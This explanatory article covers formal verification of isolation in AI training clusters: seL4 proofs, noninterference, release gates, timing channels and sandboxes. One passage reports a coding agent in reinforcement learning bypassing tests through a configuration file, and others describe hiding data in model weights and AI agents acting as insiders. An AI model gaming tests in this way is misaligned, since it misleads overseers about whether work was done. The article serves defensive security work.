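# Formal verification of isolation boundaries in machine-learning training infrastructure: what can be proven and what remains assumed

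## What separates training from deployment, and what a proof of separation says

A company that develops AI models uses some computers to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. It uses others to serve the finished model to customers. Isolation means that unfinished weights, experimental code and training data can reach live systems, and customers' data can reach training, only by routes the company has approved. The components that together enforce this form an isolation boundary. They include hardware, operating systems, network rules and hypervisors, which are programs that run several virtual machines on one computer and keep them apart.

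Most evidence that such a boundary holds comes from testing and review. Formal verification instead provides a machine-checked mathematical proof that a description of the system has a stated property in every case the description covers. How useful the proof is to the company depends on the exact property and on what the provers assumed.

### An example cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, management, and access, which faces outside networks. Training and serving both fall in the computing zone, so the boundary between them lies inside that zone, and the company has to build it from smaller parts. A cluster might have five: a training network, a fleet of sandboxes, a checkpoint store, a release gate and a serving network.

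The training network holds the current weights in the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. On each machine, a kernel (the core of the operating system) or a hypervisor controls which memory each program may access. A hardware unit called an IOMMU controls which memory devices such as the GPUs may access. Network rules limit which machines can communicate. The aim here is to prevent theft of the weights.

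The sandboxes exist because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and has its weights adjusted accordingly. When the tasks involve programming, the training system has to run code that no person has read. One training job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a description of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's sandbox platform, so even a rare isolation fault has many chances to occur. Developers isolate sandboxes in different ways. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a similar service, reports that the team behind the Kimi models used Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, for Kimi K2, and Firecracker microVMs, which are very small virtual machines, for Kimi K3. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, whereas each microVM has its own. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, every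 trial gets a fresh sandbox, and a privileged helper process that the agent cannot modify sets the sandbox's network limits. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also confines model-written experiments to environments without direct access to the most sensitive weights.

Checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, go into the store. The release gate, a program that checks approvals and signatures, then copies a chosen checkpoint to the serving network. The gate is the only approved path out. Traffic in the other direction also matters because customers' prompts may contain medical or personal data. Guo and Tomlinson note that operators sometimes resort to physically disconnected networks to keep training sets "untainted and legally compliant".

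| Part | What enforces the separation | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Training network | Kernel or hypervisor, IOMMU, network rules | Stolen weights |
| Sandbox fleet | Container or microVM, with network limits set from outside it | Untrusted code reaching production |
| Checkpoint store | Access rules and encryption keys | Stolen or altered checkpoints |
| Release gate | Program that checks approvals and signatures | An unapproved model going live |
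| Serving network | Network rules that block traffic towards training | Customer data leaking back into training |

### The parts of a proof

A theorem about any of these components has the form "if the assumptions hold, then every run of the formal model satisfies the specification."

The formal model is a mathematical description of the system, not one of the AI models that the cluster trains. It usually consists of a set of states (the contents of every register and every page of memory, for example) and a set of steps from one state to the next. The specification is a precise statement of what the component must do. An assumption is a statement about hardware, compilers, configuration or people that the proof relies on but does not establish. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A verified kernel is still part of it, but the proof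 is a better reason to trust the kernel than the care of its programmers.

Every proof rests on assumptions, so proof can raise assurance but never make it complete. Byron Cook, who leads work on formal methods at Amazon, described this in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A proof about a program typically assumes a correct processor, he said, and a proof about the processor would assume some physics, so there are "always assumptions all the way down". Amazon states in its announcement of the *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a verified hypervisor component, that the proofs of memory safety and termination hold "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate".

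A tester chooses inputs, runs the system and observes what happens. A single memory page of 4,096 bytes has 2^32,768 possible contents, so no set of tests can cover even one page, let alone every order in which two programs might use it. In *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) write that code review, testing and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs) give strong assurance but cannot show that isolation holds on every execution path. A proof can, because it holds for an arbitrary state instead of a chosen one. But a test runs on the real machine, with its actual chips and settings, and may reveal a fault that nobody thought to include in the formal model.

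In the same interview, Kathleen Fisher, who led a program at the US defense research agency DARPA on hard-to-hack vehicles, described an experiment that combined the two. An attack team that started with about six weeks' worth of knowledge had compromised Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. The program's researchers then rebuilt its software on seL4, a kernel with a proof that it keeps programs apart, and added proofs about the radio messages, the encryption and the overall layout. The attackers could now place any code they liked in the partition that ran the camera, and they attacked in flight, with two test pilots on board. They crashed only their own partition, which the rest of the system restarted. Fisher said that the people in the program had expected this and that the flight was mostly a demonstration. But the flight also tested the assumptions behind the theorem, which the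 proof could not do, by running the proved software on a real aircraft against people who wanted it to fail. The test was still limited to one set of attackers confined to one partition, and Fisher allowed that the hardware probably remained open to attack.

### Integrity and noninterference

Proofs of separation rely mainly on two properties, integrity and noninterference. Integrity means that one party cannot change another's state without permission. Noninterference means that what an observer sees does not depend on what another party is hiding. SRI, the California research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines it as the requirement that no action in one domain can influence what the other domain later sees. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) requires that each user of a shared computer find it indistinguishable from a private machine. By this standard,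 code in a sandbox should have no way to detect whether the training network exists.

Let A be a sandbox and B a training process on the same computer. For any state s, write A(s) for everything in s that policy allows A to read. Two states s and t look alike to A when A(s) = A(t), which is shortened to s ~ t. Integrity, as far as it protects A from B, then requires that whenever B takes a step from s to s′,

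A(s′) = A(s).

Noninterference requires that, for every permitted step, which takes s to s′ and t to t′,

if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′.

One of the two states is real, and the other is the state the computer would have been in if B had held a different secret. If the implication holds for every pair, A cannot distinguish the real state from the hypothetical one.

The formula covers a single step, but an attacker can take any number of steps. The unwinding theorem extends the guarantee to runs of any length. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017), a survey of attempts to verify such kernels, lists the three conditions the theorem requires. States that look alike to A must give A the same outputs. If two states look alike to A, they must still look alike after A takes the same step in both. If policy forbids B to influence A, a step by B must leave A's view unchanged. Suppose policy does forbid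 it, and B acts in one run but does nothing in another. The runs start out looking alike to A, and neither A's steps nor B's make them look different, so A sees the same outputs in both.

Part of this follows from integrity. If B's step changes nothing in A's view, then s′ ~ s and t′ ~ t, and since s ~ t, s′ ~ t′. Murray and colleagues used an existing integrity theorem for this case in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013). Most of their effort went into the harder case, in which the kernel acts for a program that may receive information, and the kernel must not read too much while doing so.

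### One bad page mapping

Suppose that A and B are virtual machines and that the computer has three pages of physical memory. Page 0 is private to A. A writes its test results to page 1, and B reads them there in order to score them. Page 2 holds a key to the checkpoint store, which B may read and nobody may change. Policy allows A to influence B through page 1 and forbids any influence from B to A. Neither machine addresses physical memory directly. The hypervisor keeps a page table for each, which translates the machine's own addresses into physical pages:

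| | Address 0 | Address 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | page 0, read and write | page 1, read and write |
| B | page 1, read only | page 2, read only |

Suppose two states, s and t, differ only in the key, which is stored in page 2 and is 7 in s and 9 in t. The policy lets A read its own registers and pages 0 and 1, which are the same in both states, so s ~ t. When A loads or stores a value, the result depends only on data that is the same in both states. When B loads the key into its registers, nothing A can read changes. If B tries to write to page 1, the processor blocks the write. When the hypervisor switches from B to A, it restores A's registers and leaves none of B's values behind. These are the only possible steps, so s′ ~ t′ in every case, and the property holds for any value of the key.

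If one entry is changed so that A's address 1 leads to page 2, the two states no longer look alike after A loads from that address, because its register contains 7 in s′ and 9 in t′. A has the key after a single instruction, even though B did nothing wrong. The entry also permits writing, so A can overwrite the key, and integrity is lost too.

The definition of A(s) has to come from the policy on what A may see, and the page table has to be checked against that policy. Suppose A(s) were instead defined as whatever A's page table lets A read. With the bad entry in place, page 2 would be part of A's view from the start. States s and t would then look different to A, so the implication would never apply to them, and in this small system the proof would succeed. The formula would be unchanged and the theorem would be true, even though the key would be in the sandbox.

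Even the correct table leaves out time, because nothing in A(s) measures it. If B takes longer to use the key when the key is 9, and A is waiting for its turn on the same processor, A can learn something from the delay. A side channel is a leak through timing, power or shared hardware state that the specification does not describe as output. Murray and colleagues state that their formal model does not represent time explicitly and that their theorem establishes little about such channels.

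### From the specification to the code

Proofs like the one above apply to a specification rather than to the code the cluster runs. A refinement proof connects the two by showing that the specification allows every behaviour of the code.

For example, suppose the hypervisor needs a free page for a new sandbox. If F is the set of free pages, the specification requires the function to return any member of F, or an error if F is empty. The code searches the pages in order and returns the first free one. If F = {2, 5}, the specification allows 2 or 5, and the code returns 2. Proving refinement means showing that, for every possible F, the code returns a member of F, or the error if F is empty. If the programmer mistakenly counted pages from one while the rest of the system counts from zero, the code would return 3 instead. Page 3 is not in F and belongs to somebody else, so the proof attempt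 would fail, and the failure would point to the mistake. Undetected, the mistake would have produced a bad mapping of the kind that exposed the key.

Code that refines a specification automatically inherits some of its properties, but noninterference needs more care. For example, code might return page 2 when the last bit of B's key is 0 and page 5 when it is 1. If both pages are free, the code refines the specification, yet A learns one bit of the key if it can see which page it received. This is possible because the word "some" in the specification left the choice of page open, and the code based that choice on a secret. Murray and colleagues therefore use a form of noninterference that rules out open choices whose outcome a user can see, and they had to make their kernel's specification more concrete to complete the proof. In the toy case, specifying "the lowest free page" removes the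 open choice, but if A and B share a pool, A can still guess how much memory B has taken, so each needs its own pool.

### The release gate and declassification

The training network exists to produce weights that will later run on the serving network, so the aim used so far, that nothing should pass from B to A, is wrong for the boundary between them. Two states of the cluster that differ only in the weights of the next release look the same to an observer on the serving network before the release and different after it. Absolute noninterference is therefore false for any cluster whose gate ever releases a model.

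What the company wants is declassification, a deliberate and specified release of information across a boundary. One way to write it down is as a policy with a detour: training may influence the gate, the gate may influence serving, and training may not influence serving directly. Ordinary noninterference handles such policies badly, because it treats influence as transitive, so that permission for the two short hops amounts to permission for the long one. Reid, in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, a reading note on a 1992 report of that name by Rushby, describes the report as what he thinks is the accepted extension to intransitive policies. Another way is to weaken the implication. Let A now be an observer on the serving network, and write R(s) for whatever the gate releases in state s. The requirement becomes

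if s ~ t and R(s) = R(t), then s′ ~ t′.

The observer may learn only what the gate releases. Chong and colleagues use a condition of this kind for Amazon's hypervisor, requiring states to remain indistinguishable "up to permitted declassification flows".

The guarantee now depends entirely on R. A useful specification of the gate would state that the gate releases one identified checkpoint, to one destination, after named people have approved that exact file. A company fears an unapproved model going live at least as much as a leak, so the specification also needs an integrity requirement that the weights on the serving network change only in a step the gate takes, and only with the required approvals.

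A gate that meets this specification perfectly can still let a great deal of information through, because the specification permits the whole file. Someone inside training could hide 125 gigabytes of data in a model with a trillion weights by using one low-order bit of each weight. A specification that treats the file as a single approved object does not rule this out, and it does not cover what the model has memorized from its training data. Serving the model after release is a second declassification, much harder to specify than the first. Every answer to a customer depends on the weights and leaks some information about them, and Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who collect answers in bulk to train an imitation.

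### Where a proved boundary can still fail

Some published security proofs have later been defeated, and Murray and colleagues sort the causes into invalid proofs, unrealistic assumptions, and properties that were too weak or did not mean what their authors thought. An invalid proof is the smallest concern when a proof assistant, a program that checks each step, has checked the proof. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* says the assumptions behind the project's proofs are much more likely to cause trouble than the proofs themselves. For the example cluster, the remaining problems take six forms.

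The specification may be wrong. Cook asks his listeners to imagine a tool that answers any question about a program with perfect reliability. Someone who liked the answers to 5,000 questions may still dislike the answer to the next. Suppose the company proves that its gate releases only checkpoints with two valid approvals, but the specification doesn't require the approvals to be for the checkpoint being released. The gate could then release an unapproved model using the approvals for last month's checkpoint, even though the proof is sound.

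The formal model may not match the hardware. Murray and colleagues give the example of a kernel moved to a new processor with additional registers. If the kernel never reads those registers and engineers forget to make it clear them when it switches programs, one program can leave messages in them for another. The proof may still go through because the model does not include the registers. Similarly, Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next user of a GPU may find remnants of the last user's data if nobody has cleared its memory properly. The model may also leave out side channels.

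Every proved component is surrounded by unverified code. Fisher recalls that CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the meaning of source programs, at first relied on incorrect assumptions about its parser, the part that reads the source text. CompCert's developers later fixed the problem. In a data center, the unverified code includes the software on each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. A proof about the kernel does not cover this controller, which works independently of the operating system and can change how the machine starts.

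Verifying a hypervisor's code does not verify its configuration, because the hypervisor enforces whatever page table or policy its operator supplies, including a bad one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists incorrect configuration among the ways to bypass a security system altogether, along with additional, less secure copies of the sensitive data. For example, an engineer might copy a checkpoint to an ordinary storage folder to investigate a fault and forget to delete it. A thief could then take that copy without crossing the verified boundary, even though every theorem about the boundary remains true.

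Physical access undermines the formal model, which has no step for a person opening the rack, attaching a probe to a cable or swapping a component. Nevo's list includes emanations, stray signals from equipment that an attacker may be able to pick up without touching anything. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the supply chain and the personnel to a related project. That division is sensible as long as readers don't mistake an analysis of the computing environment for an analysis of the data center.

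A gate that requires two approvals relies on the assumption that the two people approving do not collude or share a password, and that they look at what they sign. Employees, contractors and administrators can abuse their access or make mistakes, and Guo and Tomlinson now count autonomous AI agents as insiders too. If the company lets an agent give one of the two approvals, the assumption about that approver becomes one about how an AI model behaves, possibly a model trained on the same cluster.

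## seL4: a kernel proved to keep programs apart

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the functions that need the processor's full privileges. It manages memory mappings, threads (running programs), interrupts and the messages that programs send to one another. File systems, networking and almost all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and that they had proved the C correct with respect to a specification. Later proofs added integrity, confidentiality in the sense of noninterference, and a check of the compiled program. The seL4 project claims the highest level of assurance of any operating-system kernel, so its proofs are a good guide to how much anyone can currently prove about isolation on one computer in a training cluster.

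### Capabilities

A program on seL4 needs a capability to act on anything outside itself. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory, a thread or a message endpoint, and specifies what its holder may do with that object. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, so a program can refer to entries in its capability table but cannot write new ones.

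Suppose the sandbox A and the process B that scores its results now communicate through an endpoint instead of a shared page. A holds capabilities for its own pages and one for sending to the endpoint, and B holds one for receiving from it. A has no capability for B's memory, so no request A makes can reach that memory.

Capabilities also control how memory is allocated. After startup, all free memory is covered by capabilities for "untyped" memory, and a program that holds one can turn that region into pages, page tables or other kernel objects. If A and B each start with their own untyped region, they have the separate pools that the toy hypervisor needed. Reusing memory is harder, because a sandbox that kept a capability for a page after the page had passed to another program could read the new owner's data. The kernel therefore records which capabilities derive from which others, and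 makes sure that no capabilities to the old objects remain before it reuses their memory.

A running system may hold thousands of capabilities, too many to inspect one by one. The seL4 team describes the intended arrangement as a policy, which is a graph whose nodes are groups of objects and whose arrows represent rights such as read, write and send. A kernel state conforms to the policy if no group has more authority in it than the graph allows. The graph must also account for indirect effects. If B is waiting for a message and A sends it one, the kernel changes B's status from blocked to running, so the right to send includes a small power to change B.

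### From the specification to the C code

The proof by Klein and colleagues connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, defines what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification, 13,000 lines long, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote these as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the prototype to make it fast.

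The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. It follows that the C code refines the abstract specification. Both proofs work by simulation. Let R(a, c) mean that state a of the specification and state c of the code represent the same situation. The proof has to show that

if R(a, c) and the code can step from c to c′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′).

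If this holds for every step, the code stays within the behaviour the specification allows, however long it runs. The formal model also includes the programs that run on the kernel and allows them to make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem covers both faulty and malicious programs.

Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach. Invariants took about 80% of the effort in the proof between the two specifications. A typical invariant is that every reference the kernel may use leads to an object of the expected type. Deleting any object could break this invariant, and the team had to show that every kernel operation, including deletion, preserves it.

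The theorem rules out crashes and infinite loops in the kernel, and it implies that no program can subvert the kernel with a malformed request. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C. Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

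Whenever the kernel changes, someone has to repair the proof, so a company that adopts such a kernel can't patch it quickly and keep the proof valid. One new feature, a single-use capability for replying to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that many other parts relied on. By 2022 the proofs had grown to more than a million lines (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*, 2022).

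The abstract specification may also differ from what programmers expect. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches the reference manual. The difficulty is greatest for calls that wait. A program that asks to receive a signal may sleep until another program sends one, and any number of unrelated kernel operations can happen in the meantime. Anyone verifying the waiting program needs to know that those operations didn't change its data. Researchers verified the main message loop of the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, by assuming facts of this kind about the kernel. Sison reports that proofs of these facts are almost complete for some cases. A company that wanted to verify a release gate running on seL4 would also need such proofs.

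### Integrity

The 2011 integrity theorem states that when the kernel acts for a program, it changes only what the policy allows that program to change. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that if a state conforms to the policy, so does every state the kernel can reach from it. Without authority confinement, the integrity guarantee would be weak, since A might first acquire a capability for B's memory and then use it legitimately. The policy has to meet some conditions. For example, it must not give A the right to pass capabilities to B or to control B outright. A trusted program, such as one that creates the sandboxes, may have more rights, but somebody has to verify separately that it does not abuse them.

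Under these conditions, B's private memory stays the same whatever code A runs. Both theorems took the team only 7.4 person-months because the team proved them for the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extended them to the C code.

### Why confidentiality needed more than refinement

The same shortcut fails for confidentiality. Refinement can remove possible runs but not add them. A requirement on each run separately, such as "B's memory does not change", still holds afterwards because the remaining runs already met it. Noninterference compares runs with one another, so it can fail when some are removed. The toy hypervisor's specification let A receive either free page whatever B's key was, but the code kept only the runs in which the page depended on the key.

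Murray and colleagues needed a property that refinement preserves, so they removed from seL4's abstract specification every open choice that a user could observe, including choices that the code made harmlessly. A separate specification without open choices would have repeated about 98% of the original, according to *Verified information flow security*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The team instead put a placeholder at each point of choice and filled the placeholders in two ways. One version keeps the choices open, which simplifies other proofs and leaves room for different implementations later. The other, which the confidentiality theorem is about, replaces each choice with an abstract account of what the code does. Rewriting the specification and repairing the refinement proof took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality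 proofs.

One of the choices required changing the kernel's scheduler. In the original, the choice of what to run next could depend on the state of any program, so A could learn about B from the timing of its own turns. The team replaced it with a fixed schedule of partitions, which are groups of programs that the policy treats as one unit. Priorities now matter only within a partition. The resulting theorem covers 8,830 lines of C. It allows policies in which information can pass from one partition to another only through a third, such as the policy the release gate needs.

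The theorem also requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so drivers must poll their devices. No partition may have the authority to destroy an object it shares with another, because the other partition could detect the loss. The theorem does not guarantee confidentiality between threads in the same partition, so each sandbox that must keep secrets from other sandboxes needs its own partition in the schedule.

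### Checking the compiled kernel

Klein and colleagues had to make the substantial assumption that the compiler correctly translated the C into the machine code the processor runs. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. The seL4 team tried the verified compiler CompCert, but at first the kernel crashed because the scripts that assemble the final program relied on how the usual compiler, gcc, behaves. CompCert's proof also did not fit seL4 in principle. The proof uses its own formal interpretation of the C standard, written for a different proof assistant, and seL4 deliberately breaks the standard in a few places where a kernel has to manipulate memory directly.

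Sewell and colleagues checked the compiler's output rather than the compiler itself. They started from the formal meaning of the C code that the earlier proofs had used. A tool then derived a mathematical function describing the effect of each piece of compiled machine code and proved that the function was accurate. The proof relied on a detailed model of the Arm instruction set that researchers had tested against real chips. The team converted the C and machine-code descriptions into a simple common language and used two SMT solvers to check whether the two versions of each function agreed. For a loop, the tool searched for points where the two versions could be matched and proved by induction that they continued to match.

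The method worked for every C function in the original proof when unmodified gcc 4.5.1 compiled the kernel at optimization level 1, producing a binary of 11,736 instructions. At level 2, which seL4 normally used, it worked for most functions. Using level 1 instead made system calls 15 to 20% slower. The work took about two person-years. It replaced the compiler in the trusted computing base with the checking tool and the Arm model, which is an improvement because a compiler is far larger than either and was not written with verification in mind.

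### Which processors and configurations have proofs

Each proof applies to a specific kernel configuration on a specific type of processor. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists these configurations and still shows the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm (AArch64) as unfinished. Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, has since announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* that it has completed both the integrity and confidentiality proofs for AArch64. The checks of the compiled program cover 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

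| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Several cores under one kernel | No | No | No | No |

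The gap for x86, the architecture of most servers, is wider than the table shows. According to seL4's list of known caveats, the x86 proof leaves out the processor's support for virtual machines (VT-x) and for confining devices (VT-d), and x86 has no security theorems. The verified 64-bit Arm configuration does include hypervisor mode.

No theorem covers a kernel that runs on several cores at once. The existing proofs treat each entry into the kernel as a single sequence of steps, with interrupts off except at a few chosen points. When two cores are in the kernel, one can change a data structure while the other is between two lines of code, and a proof would have to show that every invariant holds under every such interleaving. Klein and colleagues left the problem for future work. In 2022 Proofcraft presented a roadmap with multicore verification as an eventual goal and the single-core kernel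 as a special case. McInerney's 2024 slides, *seL4 verification*, still listed "more cores" among the aims. Training servers have dozens of cores, so an ordinary seL4 installation on one would fall outside the proofs for this reason alone.

### The assumptions, one by one

The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proofs assume. The first assumption is that the kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. This code runs on entry to and exit from the kernel, and it saves one program's registers and restores another's. If it left one of B's values in a register when switching to A, A could read it, and the proofs would not reveal the mistake. Engineers have reviewed this code by hand and test it.

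About 1,200 lines of boot code are also outside the proof, which begins when the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to the executable specification, but no current configuration includes such a proof.

The security theorems assume that the kernel starts in a valid state and that the initial capabilities conform to the policy. Developers use a language called capDL to list every object and capability the system should start with. A startup program then creates them, and a proof about the program's design shows that it either reaches the listed state or halts. Only the 32-bit Arm configuration has this verified initialization. Developers must still write the list correctly, because the startup program would also carry out any mistakes in it. For example, one wrong line could create the bad page mapping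 that gave the sandbox access to B's key.

The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. Meier and Liu (2024) argue in *seL4 as a CPU Driver* that real chips do not meet this assumption, because a modern chip is a distributed system full of untrustworthy firmware and the processor that runs seL4 is only one part of it. They propose to describe the hardware formally and derive from that description which other parts the kernel has to trust.

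The formal model leaves out caches and the TLB, a small table that stores recent address translations. The proofs assume that neither affects what the kernel does, which is true if the assembly code clears them at the right moments. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) demonstrates on other software how such an assumption can fail. An attack that measured cache effects broke isolation between components verified on a model without caches. Nemati then repaired the verification by adding data caches to the security properties. The kernel's own use of address translation is a related weak point. The seL4 team proved the conditions it believes are sufficient for the kernel's memory to behave normally, but Isabelle does not check that the list is complete.

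The proofs assume that the machine has no devices that access memory directly, or that any such devices behave correctly, so a driver for one needs its own proof. An IOMMU could confine the device, but no verified configuration includes one. The assumption about devices matters a great deal for GPUs, which read and write memory constantly.

Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 project reports that, in more than 15 years of testing and deployment, it has found small defects in every class of unverified code within verified configurations, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. It has also found defects in the multicore and x86 virtualization features. Over the same period, it reports, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code or a violation of integrity. These are the developers' own counts, and they can't include defects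 that nobody noticed. Still, the same people wrote both kinds of code, so the contrast is hard to explain unless the proofs work.

### Timing channels and time protection

The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the formal model includes every channel through which information can travel. The seL4 team knows this is false, since the model leaves out time.

Suppose A and B take turns on one core. The core has a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A fills the cache with its own data. B then runs, and each address it uses pushes out some of A's data. On its next turn, A reads its data back and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache B used, and if B's choice of addresses depended on its key, they also reveal something about the key. A loaded only its own data and never accessed a page for which it lacked a capability. In the notation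 used earlier, s′ ~ t′ holds at every step. Two cooperating programs could also use the cache to send messages, with B accessing one half to send a 0 and the other half to send a 1. Researchers design defences against this deliberate signalling because whatever stops it also stops accidental leaks by the same route.

In the late 2010s, Ge and colleagues developed time protection, a set of mechanisms for seL4 intended to close such channels. As Sison summarizes the principle, the kernel must take every piece of hardware state that affects timing and either split it between A and B or reset it to a fixed condition before switching from one to the other.

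Splitting works for the large caches. The position of data in these caches depends on its physical address, so pages fall into groups, called colours, that occupy separate parts of the cache. If the kernel gives A pages of one colour and B pages of another, B cannot push out A's data. The cache's design fixes the number of colours and makes them all the same size, which wastes memory. Data that A and B share, including some kernel data, needs special treatment.

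The smallest caches, the TLB and the branch predictor (which guesses what the program will do next) are too small to split, so the kernel has to flush them at every switch. Flushing can itself leak information, because it may take longer if B has left more modified data to write back, and A could measure the delay. The kernel therefore waits after flushing until a fixed moment, late enough for the slowest possible switch, before it lets A run.

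Ge tested x86 and Arm processors and found that time protection worked as far as the hardware allowed. All of them lacked instructions for flushing some of the state, and in some cases the kernel also could not turn off the feature that held it, so certain channels stayed open. On x86 the kernel could not flush the smallest cache without flushing all the others, which is very slow. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an experimental RISC-V processor that fills these gaps. One instruction flushes all state private to the core and waits until a set time, and the large cache has partitions of adjustable size that the kernel can flush separately.

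As of July 2026, the proof that seL4 enforces time protection was still under way. The researchers have written the hardware requirements in Isabelle/HOL and are working them into the existing proofs of correctness and security. This raises the refinement problem again, because two programs can produce identical results while touching different addresses, and under time protection each address touched leaves a trace in the cache. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) deals with how to prove, for the kernel itself, that the C version uses only addresses in a certain partition, given that the Haskell version does.

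The attempt at a proof has also influenced the design. On older processors, the kernel could imitate a flush by filling the cache with its own data. The group found that it could not verify this without an exact model of how each cache chooses what to discard, which manufacturers would be reluctant to supply. A finished theorem will therefore have to assume that the hardware's own flush is complete. It will also be hard to extend to many cores. When A and B run at the same time on different cores, there is no switch between them at which to flush, so only splitting can separate them.

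### seL4 and machine learning

seL4 is mostly a kernel for embedded devices. seL4's *Supported platforms* include small boards such as the BeagleBone and the Jetson TK1. Its connection with machine learning is at the same scale: Google keeps a copy of seL4 in the code of Open Se Cura, its open-source project for low-power devices that run machine-learning models locally. That involves running a finished model on a small chip, which is very different from training a large one.

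Frontier training runs on Linux, partly because of the limits of seL4's proofs. A training server needs drivers for its GPUs and fast network cards, which manufacturers write for Linux. On seL4 these drivers would run outside the kernel, but the devices access memory directly, so the theorems would hold only if someone also verified the drivers, which are large and change often. A single-core kernel with a fixed schedule would also be a poor fit for a server with many cores and tens of thousands of sandboxes. The schedule gives every partition a turn even when it has no work to do, which would waste a lot of expensive GPU server time.

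The rest of the training software, from the libraries that program the GPUs to the tools that manage containers, is also written for Linux. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine, so none of this software has to be rewritten. seL4 could isolate that virtual machine from a second one, but only Linux would separate two sandboxes inside it. This arrangement has a proof on 64-bit Arm, for a single core, but none on x86, because the verified x86 configuration leaves out virtual machines.

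The release gate is a more plausible place for seL4. A gate runs a small, stable set of programs with a fixed configuration, and it can run on one core. The sides facing training and serving could be separate partitions, connected only through the program that checks approvals. The company would still need a trustworthy network driver and a correct list of capabilities, and it would have to verify the approval program.

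## Firecracker and KVM: partial proofs for the sandboxes that run untrusted code

The sandbox fleet is harder to verify than the release gate because it runs thousands of different programs at once, replaces them constantly, and depends on Linux. Companies therefore isolate sandboxes with Linux's own features or extra layers around it. Researchers and engineers have verified parts of two of these layers: Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running microVMs, and KVM, the part of Linux that makes it a hypervisor.

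### Why training runs so much untrusted code

A coding task in reinforcement learning starts with a bug report and a copy of the software that contains the bug. *Sandman* describes Amazon's system, in which the model runs commands and edits files in a sandbox over many turns. When the model stops, the training program extracts its changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the project's tests there to determine the reward. Each attempt can therefore use two sandboxes, and training compares several attempts at the same task. In two weeks, 122 of Amazon's training runs created 3.1 million sandboxes, about 26,000 per run, with a peak of 11,858 at once. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports a platform that supports over 10,000 at once, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a single DeepSeek cluster supports hundreds of thousands at once.

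Training can reward code that exploits a weakness in its environment. One agent at Amazon used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and the training program now excludes such files from the changes it extracts.

With this many sandboxes, small overheads add up. In sampled runs, Amazon's sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action while still holding memory and processor time. Tighter isolation can also change what the model learns. When Amazon blocked outbound network traffic, the test results changed for 11 of 500 reference solutions. Some developers have responded by isolating less. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with two Linux features that give each task its own view of the file system, which reduces storage to about 100 megabytes per environment.

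### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A program in a container sends its system calls directly to the host's Linux kernel. Linux can limit what the program sees and which calls it may make, but the same large kernel enforces those limits and serves everyone else on the machine. The documentation for gVisor, an open-source alternative, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Amazon's sandboxes are containers of this kind. The model's code runs in them as the root user, with no filter on system calls, and *Sandman* does not claim that they protect against a malicious neighbour. The paper explains that containers were chosen because microVMs need either a whole physical server or virtualization inside a virtual machine, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that blocks outbound traffic.

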